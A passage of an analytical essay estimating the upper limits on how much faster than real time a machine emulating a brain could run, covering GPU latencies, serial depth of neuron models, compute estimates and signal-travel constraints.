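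Erdil's statement about the nanosecond is also slightly too strong, since a chain of simple calculations on an H100 completes a step in 4 cycles, a little over 2 nanoseconds. A commenter on his post objected that the time between a neuron's spikes doesn't match the time of any useful mental work either. Erdil agreed and said this was a reason to avoid the metric altogether.

### What newer chips have changed

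Published measurements agree well with Erdil's figures for the A100. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports latencies of a little over 30 cycles for the A100's L1 cache, 203 to 408 for its L2 cache and 566 for main memory. At 1.41 GHz, 566 cycles take about 400 nanoseconds.

Newer chips fetch numbers from memory hardly any faster. *Concurrency Response of Plain Global Loads on the NVIDIA H100* (2026) reports fetch times of 17 nanoseconds for the H100's L1 cache, 145 for most of its L2 cache and 353 for main memory. The B200's caches are about as fast as the H100's, and Chips and Cheese found its main memory slower than that of either earlier chip. Arithmetic throughput, however, has grown about sixfold. Nvidia rated the A100 at 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, while Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran measured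 about 1,930 trillion on the B200.

Large matrix multiplications have the same problem. Jarmusch and colleagues tested several sizes on an H100 using 8-bit numbers. They printed their throughput figures a thousand times too low, as one of their own run times shows, so the durations here are calculated from corrected figures. Multiplying two matrices of 1,024 rows and columns took about 9 microseconds, at 27 per cent of the throughput the chip reached with the largest matrices. Larger multiplications took about 51 microseconds at 76 per cent and about 180 at 86 per cent. An efficient multiplication therefore still takes about as long as Erdil's 100 microseconds, although it now contains far more arithmetic.

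Complete AI models have gained somewhat more. In Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran's tests, a B200 took 12.3 milliseconds to process a text of 2,048 tokens with the language model Mixtral 8x7B, compared with 18.7 on the H200, an improved H100. Processing 32 such texts together took the B200 89.3 milliseconds, so it did 32 times the work in about seven times the time. They found that the B200 spent more time moving data and starting programs than doing matrix calculations.

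### One neural millisecond against each delay

Dividing a 1-millisecond timestep by each electronic delay gives the number of such operations a chip could perform one after another in that time.

| Operation | Time on an A100 | Number in 1 ms | Time on a newer chip | Number in 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One clock cycle | 0.71 ns | 1,400,000 | 0.5 ns (B200) | 2,000,000 |
| Read from L1 cache | 21 ns | 47,000 | 19.6 ns (B200) | 51,000 |
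| Read from L2 cache | 140–250 ns | 4,000–7,000 | 136–150 ns (B200, near half) | 6,700–7,400 |
| Read from main memory | 400 ns | 2,500 | 295–489 ns (B200) | 2,000–3,400 |
| Smallest matrix multiplication | 4.5 µs | 220 | – | – |
| Efficient matrix multiplication | 100 µs | 10 | 51–180 µs (H100) | 6–20 |

Each number is also the speedup a machine would reach if every millisecond of brain activity required exactly one such operation in series. For the 5-millisecond step in Bostrom's comparison, all the numbers are five times larger.

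Which row applies depends on the machine. Suppose a simulation advances in steps of 1 millisecond, and each spike has to pass through main memory before the next step can begin. On a B200, it could run at most about 3,400 times faster than real time, however many calculations the chip performed in parallel. If spikes passed only through an L1 cache, the limit would be about 50,000 times, but an L1 cache serves a single core and holds very little data. To get near the top row, a machine would have to avoid memory and cache reads altogether and send signals directly from circuit to circuit.

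Some memory reads do not delay a chain of calculations. When the numbers a program will need can be determined in advance, the program can request them early and keep calculating while they arrive. A read adds its full delay only when an earlier step must finish before the chip can determine what to fetch or before the data exists.

### The case for the clock rate

Several commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* defended the use of clock rates. One pointed out that if a fixed circuit's clock runs a thousand times slower, its work takes exactly a thousand times longer. The commenter accepted that clock rates alone cannot rank chips of different designs, but thought they still gave a good idea of the range in which a chip works. The rule is more useful for predicting the effect of a slower clock than a faster one, since a real chip only works up to a certain frequency.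 A faster processor clock also doesn't shorten the delay inside separate memory chips.

Another commenter, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, argued that much of the latency comes from sharing hardware. A GPU has to be able to run any program, so it repeatedly loads numbers into the same circuits and stores the results. Dedicated hardware, with a multiplying circuit for every connection in the network, would avoid this repeated loading and storing.

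The engineer estimated how much silicon the machine would need for a model with 175 billion connections. The engineer counted the equivalent of about 564,000 multiplying circuits in an H100, so the machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. The estimate seems to use Nvidia's rating for networks in which the chip can skip half the connections. The ordinary rating would double the amount of silicon. The engineer thought nobody would build such a machine for now, because slower, shared hardware earns more from the same silicon and power.

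The comment also estimates the clock rate this machine would need. The engineer assumes that the brain completes 1,000 layers of neural processing a second and allows ten cycles for each artificial layer, one for the multiplications and nine for everything else. S = 1,000,000 then requires a clock of 10 GHz, which the engineer lowers to 6.25 GHz by counting the time that fast wiring would save over nerve fibres. At the H100's 1.755 GHz, ten cycles per layer give a speedup of about 175,000 before any saving from the wiring. Elsewhere, the engineer claims a speedup of one to two million at that clock rate, which is true only if each layer takes a single cycle.

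Erdil called the proposal quite speculative and replied that such a large machine would need a much slower clock, because signals would take too long to cross it. But this objection does not refute the engineer's main point, that a general-purpose GPU does not show how fast a dedicated circuit could be.

Chips and Cheese's *Inside Nvidia GB10's Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side* reports that one type of CPU core running at 2.8 GHz takes 9 cycles, or 3.2 nanoseconds, to read from its L2 cache. The B200, a GPU, takes six times as long to read from its L1 cache. GPU designers can accept this delay in exchange for higher throughput because a GPU keeps thousands of tasks ready and works on some while others wait for data. A machine built for one fast mind would need to give up throughput for lower latency.

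### The stall in clock rates

Faster clocks are unlikely to close the gap. Intel's processors were approaching 4 GHz around 2005, when heat made further increases difficult. Production clock rates have risen much more slowly since the early 2000s, and *Are Speed Superintelligences Feasible for Modern ML* attributes later performance gains to other design changes. It lists IBM's zEC12 of 2012, at 5.5 GHz, as the production processor with the highest base clock rate. Enthusiasts ran another chip at almost 8.8 GHz that year, but had to cool it with liquid nitrogen.

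The fastest cores in Nvidia's GB10, which Chips and Cheese tested in 2025, run at up to 4 GHz, roughly the speed Intel's chips had reached twenty years earlier. The B200 runs at about 2 GHz, the figure Bostrom used in 2014. The ratio of electronic to neural speeds, which had risen since von Neumann's day, had therefore almost stopped rising before Bostrom published his comparison.

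## How many transistor steps one neural step needs

Clock rates have almost stopped rising, so the speed of a machine that copies neurons now depends mainly on k, the number of sequential clock cycles each neural step needs. Estimates of k differ widely, partly because people confuse it with the total number of operations a neuron performs. That total can be thousands of times larger, but it affects the size of the machine more than its top speed.

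### Work and depth

Computer scientists describe a parallel calculation by its work, the total number of operations, and its serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations. Zadeh and Santucci (2017) sort the operations into levels in *CME 323*, a set of Stanford lecture notes. Operations on the same level can run at the same time, but each has to wait for the results it uses from the level below. A single processor therefore needs time proportional to the work, and even an unlimited number of processors needs time proportional to the depth.

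Real machines lie in between, and Brent's theorem gives an upper limit on the time they need:

time ≤ work ÷ number of processors + depth

The unit of time is one round, in which every processor can complete one operation. If a level contains m operations and the machine has p processors, the level takes m ÷ p rounds, rounded up. Rounding up adds less than one round per level, so the number of rounds can't exceed the total number of operations divided by p, plus the number of levels. Lecture notes from San Jose State University trace this result to 1974 and describe a simple way to stay within the limit, which is to give each free processor any operation that is ready to run.

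Suppose a neuron has 10,000 synapses. A simple simulation gives each synapse a weight, a number that describes how far a spike there raises or lowers the neuron's voltage, and adds up the inputs from all the synapses. Ten thousand inputs need 9,999 additions, so a single adding circuit would take 9,999 rounds. Many circuits can instead add the inputs in pairs, leaving 5,000 sums, then add those in pairs, leaving 2,500, and so on until one number is left after 14 levels. With 100 adding circuits, the theorem gives an upper limit of 9,999 ÷ 100 + 14, or about 114 rounds, and a count level by level gives 109. With 5,000 circuits the sum takes 14 rounds, and any further circuits stay idle.

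Depth grows very slowly in a tree like this. Doubling the inputs to 20,000 doubles the work but adds only one level. The theorem ignores communication time, because it assumes every processor can reach any number in memory in a single step. Zadeh and Santucci mention that real machines have several layers of cache with different speeds, so a speedup calculated from depth alone is a best case.

### Yudkowsky and Soares's thousand switchings

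Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate of a 10,000-fold speedup depends on how many transistor switchings must happen in sequence to do the work of one neural spike. They start with a transistor that switches a billion times a second and a neuron that fires 100 times a second, so the transistor can switch 10 million times between two spikes. If the work of one spike takes 1,000 switchings in a row, a machine can do that work 10,000 times in the same interval.

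*How smart could a superintelligence get?* explains the figure of 1,000 by starting from a deliberately naive model in which every neuron is either firing or not firing at any moment. One set of transistors would store the current pattern, and fixed circuits would turn it into the next one. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but according to the paper it probably couldn't do the work of a brain, because real spikes rise and fall at different speeds and a device with fixed rules couldn't learn.

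Yudkowsky and Soares therefore assume a far more demanding case, in which hundreds of transistors represent the strength of a single spike and the spike goes through 999 interactions on its way. Each interaction changes the strength in a way that depends on the previous interaction, so no fixed circuit can shorten the sequence. They consider this assumption very generous to the brain.

They acknowledge that the estimate covers only the information a spike passes on, and leaves out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. It also doesn't predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron, down to its chemical signals, would take. They know of no agreement among scientists on how many transistors the firing computation needs, but they would be surprised if, even with as much as possible built into fixed circuits, its depth were well over 1,000 switchings.

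Their interval of 10 milliseconds between spikes is reasonable for one stage in a chain of neurons. Human fast-spiking cells can average 338 spikes a second under stimulation, so 10 milliseconds is not the shortest possible interval, contrary to what they suggest. An interval of 5 milliseconds would halve the speedup to 5,000 times, and a simulation that had to complete the thousand switchings for every millisecond of brain time would run only 1,000 times faster than the brain.

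The meaning of "switching" makes a bigger difference. Yudkowsky and Soares allow a nanosecond per switch, a full clock cycle at 1 GHz. At that rate, 1,000 operations in a row give S = 10,000. A single logic gate needs only about 10 picoseconds to switch, so 1,000 gates in a row could finish in 10 nanoseconds, which would give S = 1,000,000. Wires and storage would reduce that speedup somewhat in a real circuit.

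### The debate over what a spike contains

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same claim in their book, and some readers objected online in 2025, mainly on the grounds that a spike involves far more computation than 1,000 transistor operations. One critic reasoned that a neuron that has 1,000 synapses and fires once a second needs roughly 1,000 arithmetic operations a second, each of which takes a great many transistor operations. The critic thought the number of transistor operations per spike was probably well over 1,000 and might be in the billions.

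Defenders replied that these numbers count total operations, and that speed is limited only by how many operations must happen one after another. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers has about 5,000 gates of four transistors each, but many of the 20,000 transistors switch at the same time, and a multiplication takes around eight clock cycles. A thousand cycles are therefore enough for 125 multiplications in a row. Defenders are interpreting "transistor operations" as clock cycles, which fits the arithmetic behind the 10,000 figure.

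Another objection was based on comparing neurons with a GPU. The commenter treated one step of 7,000 fully connected neurons as the multiplication of two matrices with 7,000 rows and columns, which takes about 700 billion operations, or roughly a million cycles on an H100. But one step multiplies the matrix of connections by a single list of 7,000 activities rather than by a second matrix. This takes 7,000 times less work, about 100 million operations, and has a depth of only 14, with one multiplication followed by 13 levels of addition.

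One critic withdrew his objection during the exchange and wrote that he had been confused. Another at first disagreed with the withdrawal but later read the claim as one about serial speed. This second critic said a large advantage in serial speed could be important but doubted it would be enough to outwit human society. The critic also pointed out that a GPU has about as many transistors as a brain has neurons, so a machine that uses thousands of transistors per neuron would have to be very large.

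The defenders were right that a large amount of work doesn't imply a large depth, but that alone doesn't show that the depth is small. Yudkowsky and Soares left out the computation before a spike, which is probably the most complicated thing a neuron does.

### The depth of a firing decision

The evidence for the highest requirement comes from an experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The experimenters trained an artificial neural network to predict, to the millisecond, the spikes of a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell receiving random input. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 units each. Carlsmith estimates that it performs about 10 million multiplications, each followed by an addition,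 for every millisecond of the cell's activity.

This network's depth is small by comparison. A unit in the first layer receives signals from 1,278 synapses over 35 milliseconds, or about 45,000 numbers, and a tree of adders needs 16 levels to sum them. A unit in each of the six later layers receives 4,480 numbers, which take 13 levels. Every layer also needs one multiplication and a final nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, so the whole chain is about 108 operations long. At 4 cycles per operation, the latency of chained arithmetic on an H100, the chain takes about 430 cycles. A dedicated 2 GHz machine could therefore run the network about 4,600 times faster than the cell.

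So the depth stays below 1,000 clock cycles, as Yudkowsky and Soares expected, although it amounts to well over 1,000 gates in a row. This estimate could be too low, because the network imitates a computer model rather than a living cell, and it doesn't learn. It could also be too high, because Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network might be enough. When they removed one type of receptor from the cell model, a network with a single hidden layer could imitate it.

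Carlsmith also reports an argument from the shape of neurons, which he credits to Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the project. Dendrites, the branches that carry input to the cell body, can do some processing of their own. Because they form a tree, they have no more places for this processing than they have inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron without dendritic processing adds 1,000 inputs and then applies a non-linear function that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add 100 inputs and apply their own function first, the total rises to 1,120. The depth rises from 20 to 31 if the ten operations in each function have to run in series. Spikes that travel back along the dendrites could complicate this, and one expert he consulted was sceptical of the argument.

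### What fits into one timestep

A simulation usually advances the whole network by one timestep at a time. To reach a speedup of S = 1,000,000 with a 1-millisecond timestep, it must finish each step in 1 nanosecond, which is two cycles at 2 GHz. A 0.1-millisecond timestep leaves 0.1 nanoseconds per step, a fifth of a cycle. In general, the speedup can't exceed the timestep multiplied by the clock rate and divided by the number of sequential cycles each step takes.

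About 100 cycles per step is a fair estimate for a simple neuron on present arithmetic circuits. Eugene Izhikevich's popular model uses two equations, one for the voltage and one for recovery after a spike, and takes 13 operations to simulate one millisecond. At worst, all 13 run in series after the 14 levels of addition that sum the input, which makes a chain of 27 operations, or 108 cycles at 4 cycles each. At 100 cycles per step, S is at most 20,000 for a 1-millisecond timestep and 2,000 for a 0.1-millisecond timestep.

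| Cycles in series per timestep | Highest S, 10 ms timestep | Highest S, 1 ms timestep | Highest S, 0.1 ms timestep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 100 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 | 200 |

More realistic models are slower. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic description of how charged particles flow through the neuron's membrane, takes about 120 operations to simulate 0.1 milliseconds of activity. If these all ran in series after the input sum, S would be about 370. A dedicated circuit could probably run the model several times faster by advancing its equations in parallel.

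The right timestep depends on which features of neural activity the brain uses. Carlsmith guesses that the average spike rate is enough in many contexts but not all, and where it is enough, a 10-millisecond timestep might do. He also cites a study in which networks of very simple neurons needed steps of about 0.001 milliseconds to synchronise correctly under standard numerical methods. At 100 cycles per step, that would limit S to 20. Better numerical methods can often avoid such short steps, and the neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith typically uses 1-millisecond steps in brain models that recognise handwritten numbers.

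Custom circuits could reduce the number of cycles. Designers of multipliers already build trees of adders that postpone carrying digits until the end, so each level takes about three gates in series. Such a tree could reduce 10,000 inputs to two numbers in 13 levels, or roughly 0.4 nanoseconds at 10 picoseconds per gate. The tree and the final addition of those two numbers fit into the nanosecond available at S = 1,000,000, but leave less than half of it for the neuron's own equations and the wiring. A 0.1-millisecond timestep allows about ten gates in series, which is too few even for a multiplication.

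More processors don't remove the limit, because each timestep depends on the one before. The voltage at the end of one step is the starting voltage for the next, and the neurons that fire in one step determine the input to the next. An hour of thought contains 3.6 million one-millisecond steps. A second machine can't simulate the last half hour while the first is still simulating the first half hour, because the brain's state at the halfway point hasn't been computed yet.

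A spike usually takes at least half a millisecond to cross a synapse, so a machine with 0.1-millisecond steps can add up a neuron's inputs over several steps, and only the neuron's own equations have to finish within each step. For Izhikevich's model at 4 cycles per operation, this roughly doubles the speed at that timestep, from about 1,900 to 3,800 times real time.

### Event-driven and analog designs

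Most synapses are inactive in any given millisecond, so many simulations update a synapse only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses in the human brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ and the average firing rate at 0.1 to 1 spike a second. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would perform 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second of brain time, while one that updated synapses only when spikes arrived would perform 10¹³ to 10¹⁵.

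This event-driven approach reduces the total number of operations much more than the number of sequential steps. If each of a neuron's 10,000 inputs carries one spike a second, about ten spikes arrive in an average millisecond, and adding them takes four levels of addition instead of 14. The machine must still handle busier moments and calculate the neuron's own voltage.

Some designs also drop the timestep for neurons and update a neuron's voltage only when a spike arrives. For simple models, a formula gives the decay in voltage since the previous spike, so the machine can skip the time between spikes. But a neuron with 10,000 inputs at one spike a second receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average. If each update takes three operations in series, or 12 cycles, a second of brain time takes 120,000 cycles and S is about 17,000, which is no better than with 1-millisecond steps at 100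 cycles each. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Carlsmith's project, suggested collecting the input over a period, then calculating all the output spikes for that period together, which would reduce the number of updates.

Step counts don't apply to analog circuits. In an analog circuit, a capacitor, which stores electric charge, can take the place of the membrane. Currents from all the synapses add up on a shared wire as they arrive, so no tree of adders is necessary. S then depends on how much faster the capacitor charges than a real membrane. Engineers have built such circuits, but the chips have their own limits on precision and on how the neurons connect.

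### Estimates of the brain's operations per second

How much hardware a machine needs to get near its top speed depends on how much work it has to do. Carlsmith asked how many operations per second would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He counted additions, multiplications and similar arithmetic on numbers with fractions as operations, consulted more than 30 experts, and compared several ways of making the estimate.

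Carlsmith's main method starts from the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes that arrive at synapses every second. In the simplest model, each arrival requires one addition. He allows up to 100 operations to cover complications such as changes in the synapse's response over time, which raises the upper end to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Computing whether each neuron fires takes about as many operations, since a simulation may have to do it at every timestep. For 100 billion neurons, Izhikevich's model takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second and the Hodgkin–Huxley model about 10¹⁷. Beniaguev's network would take about 10²¹.

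Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform the brain's tasks, and he sees a less than 10 per cent chance that they require more than 10²¹. He calls the numbers rough and stresses that neuroscientists haven't settled which details of a neuron matter. When he wrote, no simulation of even the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and a published wiring diagram, behaved like the real animal across a wide range of situations.

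Other estimates cover a far wider range, mostly because they assume different levels of detail. Carlsmith lists figures from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, which range from 10¹⁵ operations a second for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for the random behaviour of single molecules. Participants at a related workshop expected the necessary level of detail to lie between a network of spiking neurons, at 10¹⁸, and a model of the brain's chemical metabolism, at 10²⁵. These higher figures are for copying a brain's internal workings, which may take much more computation than performing the same tasks.

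More recent figures for individual neurons are similar to Carlsmith's. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives 4 to 40 operations per millisecond for the simplest spiking neuron models and from a few hundred to well over a thousand for Hodgkin–Huxley models. For 100 billion neurons, the simplest models would need roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ to 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the detailed ones around 10¹⁷. Both reports rely heavily on the same 2004 paper by Izhikevich, so their agreement is weaker support than two independent estimates would provide. Zanichelli and colleagues add that Izhikevich's own model can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond when a simulation needs high accuracy.

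### How much hardware a speedup needs

Brent's theorem combines the total number of operations with their depth. Carlsmith's central figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10¹² per millisecond of brain time, and Izhikevich's model has a depth of 27 operations. If each operation takes 4 cycles at 2 GHz, a round lasts 2 nanoseconds. A B200 can perform about 1,930 trillion operations a second, equivalent to roughly 4 million arithmetic units that each finish one operation per round.

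| Arithmetic units | Equivalent in B200s | Rounds per millisecond of brain time, at most | S guaranteed if communication is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 260 | 1,027 | 490 |
| 10 billion | 2,600 | 127 | 3,900 |
| 100 billion | 26,000 | 37 | 13,500 |
| 1 trillion | 260,000 | 28 | 17,900 |
| unlimited | unlimited | 27 | 18,500 |

Ten times the hardware gives nearly ten times the speed up to about 10 billion units, but only a third more speed past 100 billion. If the brain needs 10¹⁷ operations a second at the same depth, all the hardware entries are 100 times larger, and if it needs 10¹³, they are 100 times smaller. The figure in the last row depends only on the depth, the timestep and the speed of each operation.

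A million-fold speedup of a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would require 10²¹ operations a second, which is the arithmetic capacity of about 520,000 B200s in full use. Those GPUs could not run a single mind that fast, and would fall well short even of the speeds in the table, because a message from one chip to another takes about a microsecond or more. If a simulation has to exchange messages once per millisecond of brain time, S cannot exceed about 1,000. The same GPUs would have enough arithmetic capacity for a thousand minds at S = 1,000.

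Memory makes it hard to avoid spreading a brain over many chips. At one byte per synapse, the weights alone fill 100 to 1,000 terabytes, or about 520 to 5,200 B200s, even at S = 1. Carlsmith notes that Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes he needed to store the weights in one of his simulations, so he regenerated the wiring at every timestep. Zanichelli and colleagues also consider memory and the connections between chips the main hardware obstacles to simulating mammalian brains, ahead of processing power.

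Dedicated hardware would need a circuit for every synapse. An 8-bit adder and storage for an 8-bit weight take roughly 270 transistors, and Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits are precise enough. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that comes to between 130,000 and 1.3 million chips with as many transistors as a B200, not counting circuits for wiring or learning. The number of chips doesn't depend on S. A dedicated machine needs the same silicon to run a brain in real time as to run it 20,000 times faster, as long as signals can cross the machine quickly enough.

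Giving each synapse its own circuit would leave the circuits idle most of the time. At S = 20,000, a synapse that carries 0.1 to 1 spike a second in a living brain would carry 2,000 to 20,000, so its circuit would receive a new spike only once every 100,000 to a million clock cycles. Sharing each circuit among a hundred synapses would cut the number of adders by a factor of a hundred, but the circuit would have to process spikes that arrived together one at a time, which would increase k.

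## Whether signals could arrive in time

A dedicated machine with 130,000 chips or more would be far larger than a brain, so its signals would have to travel further than spikes do. The extra distance offsets part of the speed advantage of wires over axons.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, which is about 1.7 million times Bostrom's figure of 120 metres a second for the fastest axons. This ratio equals the speedup only if a signal covers the same distance in the machine as in the brain. A spike at 120 metres a second crosses a 15-centimetre brain in 1.25 milliseconds, while a signal in fibre takes 150 nanoseconds to cross a machine 30 metres long. Because the machine is 200 times as long as the brain, the speedup falls by a factor of 200, to about 8,000.

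The figure of 8,000 is pessimistic for the brain's long connections. Most fibres between the two halves of the brain carry signals no faster than about 6 metres a second. At that speed, a spike takes 25 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres. The 30-metre machine could deliver the same signal about 170,000 times faster.

### The limit for a single connection

Suppose a spike affects the next neuron d seconds after the first neuron fires, counting both the journey along the axon and the delay at the synapse. At speedup S, the machine has to deliver the corresponding signal within d ÷ S. Part of that time, t, goes to the circuits that send, route and receive the signal. If signals travel at speed v, the longest path the machine can use is

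L ≤ v × (d ÷ S − t)

Solving for S gives the highest speedup for a path of a given length:

S ≤ d ÷ (L ÷ v + t)

If switching takes no time, then at S = 1,000,000 a connection with a 1-millisecond delay can follow a path of up to 20 centimetres, and one with a 10-millisecond delay can follow a path of up to 2 metres. The same formula gives Bostrom's dwarf-planet-sized computer at S = 1, where a signal has 5 milliseconds for each crossing and can cover 1,000 kilometres. At S = 1,000,000, that distance falls to 1 metre.

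Switching time limits S however small the machine is and however close together the two circuits are. If switching takes 100 nanoseconds, S can't exceed 10,000 for a connection with a 1-millisecond delay, or 100,000 for one with a 10-millisecond delay. The table gives the highest S for a 1-millisecond delay. For 10 milliseconds, every limit is ten times higher.

| Path length | No switching time | 10 ns | 100 ns | 1 µs |
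|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm | 1,000,000 | 91,000 | 9,900 | 1,000 |
| 2 m | 100,000 | 50,000 | 9,100 | 990 |
| 30 m | 6,700 | 6,300 | 4,000 | 870 |
| 200 m | 1,000 | 990 | 910 | 500 |

The time needed to compute each neuron's update can reduce these speeds further. A simulation with 1-millisecond steps has to update its neurons and deliver their spikes before the next step begins. If the update takes 100 cycles per step at 2 GHz, it lasts 50 nanoseconds. In a 30-metre machine with 100 nanoseconds of switching, the whole step takes 300 nanoseconds and S is at most about 3,300.

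Delays in the brain tend to grow with distance, so a machine that keeps neighbouring neurons close together gives the shortest paths to many of the connections with the tightest deadlines. A spike in a thin local axon can take over 3 milliseconds to travel one millimetre. In a machine 200 times as wide as a brain, that millimetre becomes 20 centimetres, which a signal in fibre crosses in a nanosecond. If distance were the only limit, S could then be more than 3 million.

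The difficult connections are those that carry signals quickly for their length, and those between neighbouring neurons that the machine has to separate. Flat chips have to separate some neighbours, because a neuron has neighbours on all sides and a flat layout fits fewer of them close by. Some neurons also pass current directly to each other through electrical synapses, with almost no delay, but these synapses mostly join cells that are very close together, so a designer could put both cells in the same part of a chip.

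### Delays in real wires and links

Signals inside a chip travel much more slowly than light. The wires are so thin that their resistance slows the change in voltage, and designers have to insert amplifying circuits at short intervals. Even then, a signal on a long wire typically takes about 50 to 100 picoseconds to cover a millimetre, so it travels at about 3 to 7 per cent of the speed of light. In one nanosecond it covers 1 to 2 centimetres, less than the width of a large chip. A million-fold machine would therefore have to keep its fastest connections within a small part of a chip or use better wiring.

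Delays between parts of existing chips are longer still. Chips and Cheese measured delays of roughly 100 and 200 nanoseconds between cores on a B200. For a 1-millisecond connection, these limit S to about 10,000 and 5,000. A message to a separate chip takes a microsecond or more, which lowers the limit to about 1,000 or less.

Most of this delay comes from circuits that queue, route and check messages, which a GPU needs because any core may have to send messages to any other. A machine with fixed wiring could omit many of these circuits. Designers of links between chips in one package aim for delays of a few nanoseconds. If the path were very short, a 5-nanosecond link would allow an S of 200,000 for a 1-millisecond connection. Purpose-built silicon could therefore probably exceed the limits of 1,000 to 10,000 that apply to current GPUs.

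### One multiplier for every connection

Erdil and the engineer who proposed a multiplying circuit for every connection argued about the machine's size in the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. Erdil considered a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers. The engineer had counted 564,000 in an H100, so the machine would need about 2 billion times that chip's area, or roughly 2 square kilometres of silicon. Light takes over 3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock signal that had to cross the machine on every tick could run at no more than about 300 kilohertz. That is 300 times the 1 kilohertz the engineer had assumed for the brain, far short of a million. Erdil added that several round trips per tick would lower the rate further, and that later layers of a network have to wait for earlier ones. He conceded that at such low clock rates the machine might produce little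 enough heat to be built upwards as well as outwards.

The engineer replied that the limit applies only to a single piece of silicon with one clock. The proposed machine would have about 10,000 separate chips, with a cluster for each layer of the network and optical links between them. Each chip could keep its own fast clock.

This answers the objection about the clock, but signals still take time to travel. Another commenter said that a larger machine can keep a fast clock while messages between distant regions take more cycles, just as processors now need more cycles to read from memory than they used to. Erdil answered that the effect on the delay per token would be similar. He is right about any result that has to cross the whole machine. A signal takes 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of optical fibre, which limits S to 200 for a 1-millisecond connection, regardless of clock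 speed.

But most signals don't need to cross the whole machine. If each layer sends its results only to the next, the delay depends on the distance between those two layers. The engineer's layout could therefore be much faster than Erdil's calculation suggests, although the engineer also made the distances too short.

In the calculation for a human reaction, the engineer allows a total of 1 metre of cable for 187 layers of processing. Light in a hollow fibre crosses that distance in about 3.3 nanoseconds. But the engineer also estimates that a model with 175 billion connections would need 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, or about 250 square metres. Divided among 187 layers, that is 1.35 square metres per layer, so each layer would be more than a metre across. In a fully connected network, some signals would have to travel about that far at every layer, not just once across all 187.

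Even at the speed of light, a signal takes 3.9 nanoseconds to cross 1.16 metres, but the engineer's schedule allows only 1.6 nanoseconds per layer for calculation and travel combined. Adding ten cycles at the H100's clock rate to the crossing time brings the time per layer to 9.6 nanoseconds and lowers S to about 170,000, not counting any delay in the optical links. If switching adds 100 nanoseconds per layer, S falls to about 15,000.

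The engineer also describes the machine as pipelined, which means each multiplier starts on the next input as soon as it finishes the last. Pipelining increases throughput but doesn't speed up a single chain of thought.

Erdil's estimate of a kilometre is probably much too long for a machine that copies neurons. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, so his method assigns about 142,000 to each connection. That includes a share of the caches and control circuits that make a GPU programmable. A synapse in a simple model needs only about 270 transistors.

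At that rate, a brain needs 130,000 to 1.3 million chips like the B200, each with about 16 square centimetres of silicon. That is roughly 210 to 2,100 square metres in total, not counting circuits for wiring and learning. Laid out as a square, the silicon would be 14 to 46 metres wide. A 1-millisecond connection across the full width would limit S to 14,000 for the smallest square and 4,400 for the largest. A 10-millisecond connection would allow an S ten times as high.

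Real chips also need space for packaging, power and cooling. Nvidia sells racks that hold 72 of its B200-generation chips. If each rack takes up 2.5 square metres of floor, including aisles, the smaller machine would be about 67 metres wide, and S for a 1-millisecond connection across it would be about 3,000.

Stacking the silicon would shorten the signal paths. In layers a tenth of a millimetre thick, 210 square metres of silicon would form a cube about 28 centimetres wide, and 2,100 square metres a cube about 59 centimetres wide. At the speed of light in fibre, a signal would cross these cubes in about 1.4 and 3 nanoseconds. Connections that take 3 milliseconds or more in the brain could then run a million times faster if switching took no time, and designers could place the ends of faster connections closer together. The amount of silicon therefore doesn't by itself rule out a million-fold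 speedup unless the silicon has to lie flat. Cooling such a block would be a separate problem.

### How many messages a brain sends

Signals arrive late even over a short link if too many are waiting to use it. Larger computers are more likely to have this problem, because the number of connections needed for fast communication grows faster than the number of processors. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* suggests that communication is a bottleneck for the brain too, and estimates that the brain uses at least 10 per cent of its energy for communication.

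TEPS (traversed edges per second) measures how fast a computer moves information between its parts. The Graph500 benchmark uses it to rank supercomputers. The test program builds a large random graph, a network of points joined by lines called edges. It picks 64 starting points at random and searches outward from each one, first to its neighbours, then to their neighbours, until it has reached every point connected to the start. The score is the number of edges the machine follows per second.

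A brain can't run this test, but a spike that arrives at a synapse has also travelled along one connection in a network. AI Impacts therefore multiplies 180 to 320 trillion synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, which gives 18 to 640 trillion spike arrivals a second. A computer that simulated every connection and spike in real time would need at least this rate.

The estimate leaves out communication inside neurons. It also assumes that busy neurons have about as many synapses as quiet ones, and that following an edge conveys about as much information as a spike. A spike can convey more if its exact timing matters, but doubling the number of moments at which it could arrive adds only one bit. One author expected the difference to be less than a factor of two.

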